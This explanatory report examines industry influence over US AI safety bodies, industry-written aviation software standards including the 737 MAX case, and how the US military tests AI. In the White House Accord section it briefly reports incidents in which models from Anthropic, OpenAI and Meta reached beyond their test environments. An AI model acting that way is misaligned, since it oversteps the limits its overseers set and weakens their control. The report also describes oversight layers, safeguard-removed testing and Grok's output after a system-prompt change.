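NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium to help its new AI Safety Institute develop guidelines and tests. From November 2, 2023 to January 15, 2024, it accepted letters from organisations describing what they could contribute. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, NIST received more than 600 letters, and the consortium had more than 200 members by early February. Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner pool expertise, data or equipment. VentureBeat reported that members also had to pay $1,000 a year.

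The fee is too small to buy much influence. At $1,000 a year each, even 280 members would pay $280,000, while NIST's annual budget was just over $1.6 billion. But VentureBeat found it unclear where the institute's own funding would come from, and Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics, told the publication that the institute was an "unfunded mandate". A body with little money depends more on the engineers, models and test facilities that its members lend it, and a large contractor can spare an engineer more easily than a small civil rights group can.

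Membership gives a company the chance to persuade NIST's scientists and the other members, but NIST warned applicants that it might not use everything they submitted. NIST and the other members can also influence the company. In ExecutiveBiz's *GE Aerospace Added to NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium*, Paul Ardis of GE Aerospace said the company wanted to share the lessons of its internal AI board and to learn how to manage new AI better.

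### The defence and aerospace members

NIST's first membership list dates from February 2024, and NIST last updated the current one on October 20, 2026. The count below covers the five biggest prime contractors and their divisions, other makers of aircraft, engines or rockets, defence technology firms, and large contractors that work mainly for the federal government. It leaves out the other frontier developers, general technology and consulting companies, universities, non-profit research centres and small contractors.

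| Company | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | No | Yes |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Yes | No |
| GE Aerospace | No | Yes (research arm) |
| General Dynamics | No | Yes (information technology arm) |
| Lockheed Martin | No | Yes |
| Northrop Grumman | Yes | Yes |
| Palantir | Yes | Yes |
| RTX | No | Yes |
| Science Applications International Corporation | Yes | No |
| Scale AI | Yes | Yes |
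| SpaceX | No | Yes (as SpaceXAI) |
| **Total** | **5** | **9** |

Northrop Grumman was the only one of the five biggest prime contractors on the first list, but all five are on the later one. Anduril and Shield AI are on neither. The consortium grew from about 225 names on the first list to more than 290 members in December 2024, then shrank to about 190 names on the later list. Defence and aerospace companies make up about 5 per cent of the later list (nine companies), up from about 2 per cent of the first.

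Some groups that might have argued with the contractors are missing from the later list, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Others, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, are still members, and the World Privacy Forum appears only on the later list. The lists don't include joining dates or reasons for leaving. NIST required existing members to sign an amended agreement in 2026, so some organisations may be missing only because they did not sign it.

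The contractors' 5 per cent share is weak evidence for or against their influence. It would not let them dominate a general meeting, but the detailed work happens in smaller groups, where two or three diligent engineers can shape a document.

### What the consortium produced

In 2024 the members worked on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. They met in person for the first time that December. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented a template for organisations to report voluntarily on how they manage risk, research on measuring whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and an assessment of the difficulties of protecting models against deliberate misuse.

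The work did not explicitly cover military uses. None of the five subjects, and none of the nine broader areas in which NIST had invited contributions, concerned weapons, targeting or aircraft. Testing whether a model helps with nerve agents matters to an army, but the agenda suited a frontier developer better than a company used to certifying jet engines. Since the consortium was not writing rules for weapons, its defence members had little opportunity there to loosen them. They also had less opportunity than their supporters hoped to share their knowledge of hazard analysis.

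NIST's account of the meeting does not attribute any of the work to particular members, so it can't show whether Northrop Grumman, Palantir or GE Aerospace contributed any text. The effect of public comments is easier to trace. For example, anyone can compare Northrop Grumman's 2022 comments on the definition of accuracy in NIST's risk framework with the drafts before and after them.

### A new name and wider aims

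On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium kept some of its earlier work but added wider aims, such as encouraging AI adoption and promoting American AI products. FedScoop described the new direction as continuing a trend away from safety.

The change suits many suppliers, whose trade association had pressed the White House for wider use of AI the year before. But NIST attributes the reorganisation to a presidential order and the administration's AI Action Plan, and the administration may have needed little persuading. Under Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture, policy may have moved towards the industry's interest, but there is no evidence that consortium members caused the move.

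According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the consortium's activities were to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, in six task groups. One group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI, which then go to the private-sector committees that produce consensus standards. A company is more likely to have a lasting effect in this group than anywhere else in the consortium, because the committees start from the group's text. If a contractor's engineer proposed that a supplier's own test results should be enough evidence for a component it has sold before, and the proposal stayed in the draft, anyone on the committee who disagreed would have to argue for removing it. An aerospace engineer could equally add a good requirement, such as that every test report state the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

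Another group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on making large language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. This is national security work, but it does not involve weapons. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, says NIST may form more groups for national security research and would choose their participants at its sole discretion. If it does, the consortium's open admissions would not apply to the work that matters most to military suppliers.

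The consortium has also become harder to follow from outside. NIST promised in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) that the work would be "open and transparent". Its current joining page offers the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes to members. Members may describe their role in public only in set wording, and they must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. The wording states that NIST does not endorse any product, so one likely purpose is to stop companies from using their membership in advertising. That aim is sensible, but the rule also prevents members from telling the public if a contractor weakens a draft.

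NIST knows who takes part, because every person who contributes, even informally, has to be named in their organisation's agreement. If NIST published those names alongside successive drafts and comments, outsiders could trace much of the influence that is now invisible.

### The Homeland Security board

Northrop Grumman also briefly held a more exclusive seat. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security created an AI Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. The 22 members included Kathy Warden, Northrop Grumman's chief executive, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders and elected officials.

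In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that recommended voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. The framework carried the board's collective authority, so Warden's contribution is hard to separate from anyone else's. It covered infrastructure rather than weapons, so it gave Northrop Grumman little direct say over the rules for its main products.

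The board lasted about nine months. In January 2025, as President Trump took office, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. Some of the most powerful executives in the country could not save the board, or did not try to. Governments can take such seats away, which limits how much a company can rely on one.

### Testing agreements with frontier developers

The government assigned military questions about frontier models to a taskforce on which suppliers have no seats. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes this group, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which began in November 2024. CAISI chairs it. The first participants came from the Pentagon, including the CDAO and the National Security Agency, and from the energy, homeland security and health departments. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were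 taking part.

The taskforce's remit covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, as well as "conventional military capabilities". Its member agencies develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments. Keeping companies off the taskforce removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its members include the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose mission is to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. An agency that wants to buy a model quickly may also prefer not to find problems that would delay the purchase.

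The taskforce still needs models to test, and the developers control those. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the AI Safety Institute, giving it access to new models before and after release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM. CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

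Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. To find out whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, testers need a version that will try to answer. A refusal from the public version would show only that the safeguard worked that time. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies take part through TRAINS.

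Voluntary testing gives a developer more leverage than a seat in the consortium does. CAISI can't compel a company to hand over a model, so it depends on the company's cooperation. A developer that disliked a test could send the model too late for thorough testing, or decline to send the version without safeguards. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, and 40 evaluations suggest considerable cooperation. The possibility may still affect what CAISI asks for.

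The government also has some leverage. MeriTalk reported that CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The announcement did not list the changed terms, so outsiders can't judge who gained from them.

Four of the five developers with these agreements are military suppliers, though none is Palantir, Anduril or one of the five biggest prime contractors. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX, xAI's parent, joined the Pentagon's classified networks under the agreements of May 1, 2026, four days before CAISI's announcement; Anthropic is the exception. A developer can therefore give the same model to CAISI for testing and to the Pentagon for use. But a CAISI result for a model alone would not cover Palantir's targeting platform, which combines a model with other software and military data.

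Companies have to persuade other offices besides CAISI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. Its priorities may now depend more on the president's staff than on anyone in industry, although a chief executive who can reach the White House no longer needs to win over CAISI's scientists.

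Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the administration had settled the details of its August 2026 framework for voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities and would now discuss them with companies. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting the next day. By that account, officials wrote the tests before the meeting, which is some evidence that the developers did not dictate them. But officials and developers may have talked earlier, and because the framework was still unpublished in September, outsiders could not check whether it changed after the meeting.

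### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Elon Musk signed for xAI, which the White House was listing as SpaceX by December. SpaceX is the only aerospace manufacturer among the signatories, and it is included because of the models it acquired with xAI, not its rockets. Palantir, Anduril and the prime defense contractors did not sign.

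Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
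4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into other systems, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

On December 3 the companies and the administration set December 31, 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal team, hiring the auditor and announcing a process for putting the controls in place, according to Reuters' report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same day.

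The dates make the Accord easier to check, since each company is due to have hired an auditor by New Year. But the Accord is still not enforceable, because it creates no new legal requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. The four layers specify who checks the controls but not how reliable the controls must be. Khlaaf and Myers West want public bodies to set that kind of threshold. At SpaceX, the independent committee would be part of a board elected by shareholders, and Musk was expected to control most of the votes.

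The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety, which may matter more than the audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the text refers vaguely to possible future "laws or regulations". If Congress later wants to put a standard into law, the companies' own may be the only detailed one available. A defence supplier outside the group would then have to follow rules that SpaceX, Google and OpenAI had helped write. These rules would concern the dangers of general-purpose models, and might be of little use for deciding whether a drone can distinguish a bus from a troop carrier.

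Basu describes the Accord as formal industry self-regulation. Among these bodies, it is the clearest case of a policy that gives companies what many of them want, but it is less clear that they talked the government into it. Trump had already resisted calls for new safety rules, and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories also did not all want the same thing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

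### Seats and outcomes

Anthropic's case suggests that seats don't bring much influence. If they did, the companies with the most seats should do best in government decisions that affect them. Anthropic was a founding member of the consortium, its chief executive sat on the Homeland Security board, and it was one of the first two companies to let the institute test its models, but the Pentagon still ordered its models off classified systems in a dispute over limits on military use.

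Anduril, by contrast, appears on neither of the consortium's lists, has no announced testing agreement with CAISI and did not sign the Accord. Yet its defence revenue rose more than thirtyfold between 2019 and fiscal 2025, and one of its former senior directors now runs the Army's acquisition strategy as undersecretary.

The two cases suggest that a list of committee members is a poor guide to who has power over military AI. A company can sit on several safety bodies and still lose the argument that matters most to it, or join none and do very well through sales and personal connections. Two companies can't settle the question, though. Anthropic may have won smaller, unreported concessions through its seats, and Anduril's growth may owe more to its products than to its contacts.

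## Do industry-written aviation standards hold manufacturers to account?

Civil aviation offers better evidence than NIST's consortium of what suppliers do when they help write the rules. Manufacturers' engineers have written aircraft safety standards for decades, anyone can buy the published standards, and independent investigators examine the crashes. Flying has become far safer over that time, but Boeing also got a fatally flawed flight-control system on the 737 MAX through the same process.

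### From the law to the standard

Congress lets the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certify an aircraft design only if the agency finds that the design meets the regulations. Those regulations are short and limit how likely each class of failure may be, but they don't specify how to write software.

The FAA publishes "means of compliance", which are methods it will accept for showing that a design meets a regulation. For software, an FAA circular lists DO-178C, a consensus standard from RTCA, a private standards body in Washington. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same text as ED-12C, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also accepts. A manufacturer may propose another method but must convince the regulator that it is good enough. Most don't try, so DO-178C works much like a rule even though it has no legal force.

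Companies supply most of the people who write the standards. EUROCAE has 12 staff and draws on about 5,000 experts from nearly 500 member organisations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some of those members are military suppliers. An engineer from Helsing, the German defence start-up, chairs the EUROCAE group on aviation software, which is revising several documents that accompany DO-178C.

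Regulators can accept industry-written standards quickly. In early 2024 a group now chaired by engineers from Safran and Denso published guidance on proving the endurance of electric and hybrid aircraft engines. EASA recognised it as a proposed means of compliance about ten months later. EASA's staff may have moved quickly because they had followed the work closely or because they did not look very hard at it, and we can't tell which from the dates alone.

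### What DO-178C checks

Suppose an airliner has to warn its crew if it descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up. Under DO-178C, engineers write this as a high-level requirement. They break it into low-level requirements precise enough to program from, such as comparing the height reading with 500 twenty times a second. Each piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and each requirement must trace forward to code and a test. Code without a requirement is a problem even if it runs perfectly, because nobody has assessed what it might do.

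All this is good evidence that a program meets its requirements, but not that the requirements are right. Engineers are supposed to check the requirements earlier, in the hazard analysis.

A neural network passes some of DO-178C's checks too easily. Its code is mostly multiplications and additions with few branches, so a handful of tests can run every line and still reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves. The behaviour comes from the weights, which do not trace back to any written requirement.

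An Airbus project shows the difficulty of writing requirements for a trained network. Helicopters have no sensor for their own weight, so operators add up a deliberately pessimistic estimate. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate the weight from flight data during take-off. They could not write the usual kind of requirement, which specifies the correct output for a given input, because nobody knows the formula that connects the two.

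This may not matter much for the least critical software. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) went through DO-178C's objectives for level D, the lowest level that has any, and concluded that a neural network could meet them. Levels A to C require much more detailed evidence about the code, and manufacturers wanted a new standard for those levels.

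### The committee

In 2019 EUROCAE and SAE, an American engineering standards body, set up a joint committee to write an aviation standard for AI. In Europe the committee is called WG-114 and its draft standard ED-324. In the United States they are called G-34 and ARP6983.

The committee's two chairs work for Airbus and for Thales, a French defence and electronics group, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. Its secretary is from Simmonds Precision Products, an equipment maker. EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025) features committee members from Boeing and RTX's Collins Aerospace. In another episode, Françoise Triboulet of EASA explains how the draft corresponds to EASA's guidance.

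The people leading the drafting are employed by companies that would have to meet the standard, though an EASA employee also takes part. Her participation gives EASA an early chance to object, but it may also make the agency less inclined to reject a text that its own staff helped to shape.

### What the draft requires

The draft splits development into two halves, which *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes as a W made of two Vs. Engineers design and validate the model in the first V, then build it into the aircraft's hardware and verify it there in the second.

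Engineers begin by defining the operating conditions. For the helicopter, Valot and colleagues list 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, and give each a permitted range. The network receives about 12 seconds of these measurements at a time. If any measurement is out of range, the software must mark its weight estimate as invalid.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) explains that training data have to represent the conditions in which the model will work, so the data requirements follow from those conditions. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) applies this to a camera that finds the runway during landing. Engineers calculate where the runway would appear in the image across the range of permitted approaches, and experts add other features that matter. The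 engineers then use this information to set requirements for the pictures. If they can't collect pictures that meet those requirements, they may have to narrow the conditions in which the aircraft can use the camera, or redesign the system.

Engineers next judge the learning itself, using data the model has not seen. Valot and colleagues set statistical limits instead of specifying exact outputs. The average error must be below 3 per cent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, and the estimates must account for more than 80 per cent of the variation in true weight. Valot and colleagues also require enough test data to be 99 per cent confident that performance in service will be within 5 per cent of the test result, which makes the effective limit on the average error 3.15 per cent.

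Finally, the trained model becomes ordinary aircraft software, and DO-178C applies. Valot and colleagues require the installed version to give the same output as the trained one, bit for bit.

Khlaaf and Myers West complained that frontier developers' safety claims contain no numbers of this sort. These numbers can be checked, but they are averages. For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of 10,000 kilograms, the average error must stay below 300 kilograms. If the estimate were wrong by 200 kilograms on 99 take-offs and by 4,000 on the hundredth, the average error would be 238 kilograms and the model would pass that test. That is probably fine for planning maintenance, but Airbus also has a cockpit warning in mind, and for that use the 4,000-kilogram error is what matters.

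Manufacturers will also have some room for interpretation. Valot and colleagues found it unclear how requirements under the new draft should connect to those under DO-178C, and proposed treating them as the same. They also store the learned weights in a data file separate from the code, so that Airbus could retrain the model without redoing the code's paperwork. This is sensible because the code would not have changed, but retraining would change the helicopter's behaviour, so a regulator would need to make sure that each retrained model went through the statistical tests again.

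Valot and colleagues note that the draft does not cover unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. This affects their own design, which would use an unsupervised model to recognise unfamiliar flight data. The draft also leaves reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for later. The committee plans a report on the gaps by mid-2027.

The committee has not finished the main standard either. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from August 1 to mid-September 2025, including from non-members who registered. The committee then aimed to publish in the third quarter of 2026 but missed that date. In early December, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026.

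### What the regulators wrote

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets a direction but does not give manufacturers a way to certify anything. It separates "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and plans to start with low-risk uses. It warns against treating AI as a person, since responsibility has to stay with the people and companies behind it. One of its guiding principles is to use industry consensus standards.

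EASA has written much more. It published its second AI roadmap in May 2023 and gives detailed technical guidance in a series of "concept papers". The papers are not binding in general, but EASA reported in the roadmap that it was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements a regulator writes for a design with features the ordinary rules don't cover.

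In a September summary for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI by how it relates to the human user. Level 0 covers background analysis with no link to decisions. At level 1 the AI assists a person, at level 2 it can make decisions or act under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the possible safety impact will also affect how much evidence it wants, as it does for conventional systems.

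On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI in aviation, partly to implement the EU's AI Act. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* explains that they cover AI levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, with generative AI to follow. The rules would therefore cover some systems that the draft industry standard does not. A concept paper that EASA released for comment in June 2026 adds reinforcement learning and level 3.

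EASA and the committee have influenced each other. EASA's proposal cites the committee's draft, and the committee had mapped that draft to EASA's concept paper. EASA had published two versions of the concept paper before the committee had a mature draft, so the regulator was not simply adopting a finished industry text.

It is too early to say whether manufacturers' comments changed much. EUROCAE says in its annual report that its consultation drew extensive comments and that the committee reached "strong alignment" on the technical content, but it does not say who wanted what. EASA's consultation closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) found that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal, applying the general rules to particular parts of aviation, was also still to come.

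The Aerospace Industries Association wants AI to face the same safety target as conventional systems. EASA's stated position is close to that, since it expects its rules to maintain the current level of safety. But EASA also wants "additional evidence, controls and oversight" where AI could affect safety, so a manufacturer would have more to prove even if the target stayed the same.

Another EUROCAE group is drafting a standard for lower-risk software, which may be a better test of the industry's influence. Engineers from Garmin, an avionics maker, and DLR, the German aerospace centre, chair the group. A failure that requires level A software on a large airliner may require only level C on a small aircraft, and the group thinks even level C is sometimes too demanding. It wants something between levels C and D, partly to help drone start-ups that find DO-178C hard to follow. Any such method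 has to meet criteria that EASA and the FAA have agreed. It would support the critics if the regulators accepted much weaker evidence without good data on the risk, while sending the method back would show that their review had worked.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. False readings from one sensor on each aircraft triggered MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots lost control and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

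The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work, because it has too few engineers to examine everything itself. Boeing chose and paid the staff who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf. According to a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

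Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre. During development it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reported in October 2019 that the FAA's staff did not fully understand MCAS and had too little involvement to assess it independently. The panel thought the staff would probably have looked harder if they had known the details. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

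Boeing made the decisive mistake before anyone wrote the code, when it assessed the hazard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, found in September 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, but its simulator tests did not reproduce a false sensor reading along with all the cockpit alarms it would set off. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on one sensor, because no single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophic failure.

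Boeing had evidence that it was wrong to assume the usual four-second pilot response. The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency.

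Checks under DO-178C could not have caught the error in MCAS, because the software largely did what its requirements specified. They should have caught a different error, in the alert that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing's requirements made the alert standard, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it was not a safety problem, planned to fix it in 2020, and did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

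This bears directly on the AI standard. Valot and colleagues assume that a safety assessment has assigned their weight estimator to level C, and everything that follows depends on that. If the assessment were wrong, Airbus could meet every later requirement and still have an unsafe product. Boeing's faulty assumption about pilots is also common in AI, where companies often count on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. EASA now warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

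The MAX is stronger evidence of industry influence, by Carpenter and Moss's test, than anything in the NIST consortium's record. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. But the deception concerned only one aircraft, and it did not require a committee to weaken a standard. Weeks before the first crash, Congress also made the FAA's position harder by passing a law that pressed the agency to delegate more fully.

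### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new feature before letting the manufacturer approve that feature.

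These changes closely match the inquiries' findings, but it is less clear whether they changed Boeing. In February 2024, experts appointed under the act reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other staff had different views of the company's safety culture, and that managers could still retaliate against employees who acted for the FAA. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts. The fault was in Boeing's manufacturing, which the FAA also regulates, rather than in certification.

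Since then, the FAA has limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month, and it did not let the company resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some of them until September 2025.

### The accident record

Flying has nevertheless become much safer. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) calculated that the chance of a passenger boarding an airliner anywhere in the world and dying in an accident or attack fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes.

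The safety record can't show how much industry-written standards contributed, since engines, pilot training, weather forecasts and collision warnings improved over the same years. The record does rule out the simplest version of the capture argument, that companies writing their own standards will always produce worthless ones. But a good average can hide an unsafe model of aircraft. When regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, fewer than 400 were in service and two had already crashed.

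### What military AI lacks

The 737 MAX case came to light largely because people outside Boeing and the FAA could find out what happened. The NTSB publishes its findings, and it neither writes aviation's rules nor promotes the industry. The armed services mostly investigate their own accidents, and they keep much of what witnesses tell their safety investigators confidential so that people will speak freely. That can help a service learn, but it leaves outsiders with less information. If an AI system picks the wrong target, there may also be no crash site that investigators can reach.

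Liability gives civil manufacturers another reason to be careful. The 2021 settlement cost Boeing more than $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the victims' families and $1.77 billion for airlines, and the families could also sue. Military suppliers have more protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, and his father sued the manufacturer, blaming an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

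The duty to warn is useful because a supplier that hides a known fault loses the defence, but it gives suppliers no reason to look for faults. A frontier developer might struggle to use the defence for a general-purpose model, since it would be hard to argue that the government had approved precise specifications for a product with no specified function. Courts have not yet decided how the defence applies to such models.

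Civil aviation also shares information about near misses. NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and controllers since 1976, and airlines pool flight data through an FAA programme. Because thousands of similar aircraft fly similar routes every day, operators can use a fault on one to look for problems on the rest. Secrecy makes such sharing much harder for military AI, though the incident databases in the 2027 defence bills would be a start.

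Shared data improve safety only if somebody acts on them. After the Lion Air crash in Indonesia, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency told airlines how pilots should respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crash came about three months after the analysis. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found records, which the FAA had not acted on, of 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes there in little more than three years.

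Foreign regulators were the last check on the 737 MAX. China grounded it the day after the Ethiopian crash, and EASA and others followed before the FAA did. A manufacturer that wants to sell airliners abroad has to satisfy these regulators as well as its own. Armed forces, however, decide for themselves whether a system is fit to use, and no foreign authority can stop the US military from using a targeting system.

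## Who tests military AI, and how independent are the tests?

With no outside regulator, the US military depends on its own tests to catch faults in the AI it buys. Government testers run the formal trials, but suppliers do much of the earlier testing, know most about how their products work, and often monitor them after delivery. The Pentagon office that checks the armed services' testing has had far fewer staff since May 2025.

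### From the supplier's laboratory to the field

A weapon normally goes through two kinds of test before troops depend on it. The Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, says developmental testing aims to ensure that a system can meet its design requirements. Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. Somebody also has to monitor the system in service, because AI that worked last year may fail after an update or a change in the enemy's tactics.

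The army in the earlier example wants software to pick out enemy vehicles in drone footage. In developmental testing, the supplier's engineers run the software on images whose contents they already know and count its mistakes. The government office managing the purchase may repeat some of these tests or only read the results. At this stage the supplier usually holds the model, the training data and most of the test data, and the contract determines how much of this the government can see.

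For the operational test, the army gives the drone to a typical unit while other troops play an enemy with camouflage, decoys and jammers. The army's own testers collect the data. But they may have the software only as a finished product, in which case they can count its mistakes but not find the cause. Toh and Ayoub warn that the military may struggle to test or secure a system if the vendor keeps ownership of key parts of it.

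After delivery, the footage and logs stay on military networks, where the supplier may not see them, even though its engineers are often the people best able to interpret them. The supplier can also change the product, which can make earlier tests out of date. In July 2025, xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler after the company altered its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that developers, and even adversaries, can always nudge a model towards a particular view in this way.

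Operational trials are realistic but small. Suppose the software may mistake no more than one bus in 10,000 for a troop carrier. Testers would need about 30,000 separate sightings of buses, without a single mistake, to be 95 per cent confident that it met that limit, according to the calculation used for airliners. A field trial with 300 sightings and no mistakes would show only that the error rate was probably below 1 per cent.

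Testers therefore have good reason to use simulations and the supplier's own results as well. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) wants to do much more of this. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) sets out plans to use data from contractors' tests and early use in the field, and to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Finding faults early saves money, and more data allows firmer conclusions. But if the supplier provided 29,700 of the 30,000 sightings, the result would depend mostly on how the supplier chose its pictures.

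### What trials have caught and missed

Performance can fall sharply when conditions change. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report on target-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System. The software correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent of the time in falling snow. Soldiers managed 84 per cent. In a 2021 Air Force test, another system detected missile threats only 25 per cent of the time because the footage came from a different angle than its training data. Newer software is probably much better, but testers still have to try it in difficult conditions such as snow.

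During an exercise off California, the Navy used Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, to control drone boats made by BlackSea Technologies, but struggled to coordinate and steer them. The Navy called a safety stand-down, a pause to deal with a hazard. According to Toh and Ayoub, the two contractors' software did not work together properly, and Anduril said it later fixed this. Anduril's drones had also crashed in separate Army and Air Force tests. The company replied that testing should "catch issues in controlled settings rather than in the field".

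That is a reasonable defence, since it is much better to find a fault in an exercise than in a battle. But each company could have tested its own product thoroughly and still missed a fault that appeared only when the Navy combined the products. The same could happen when an integrator puts a frontier developer's model into its own platform, so somebody has to test the combination.

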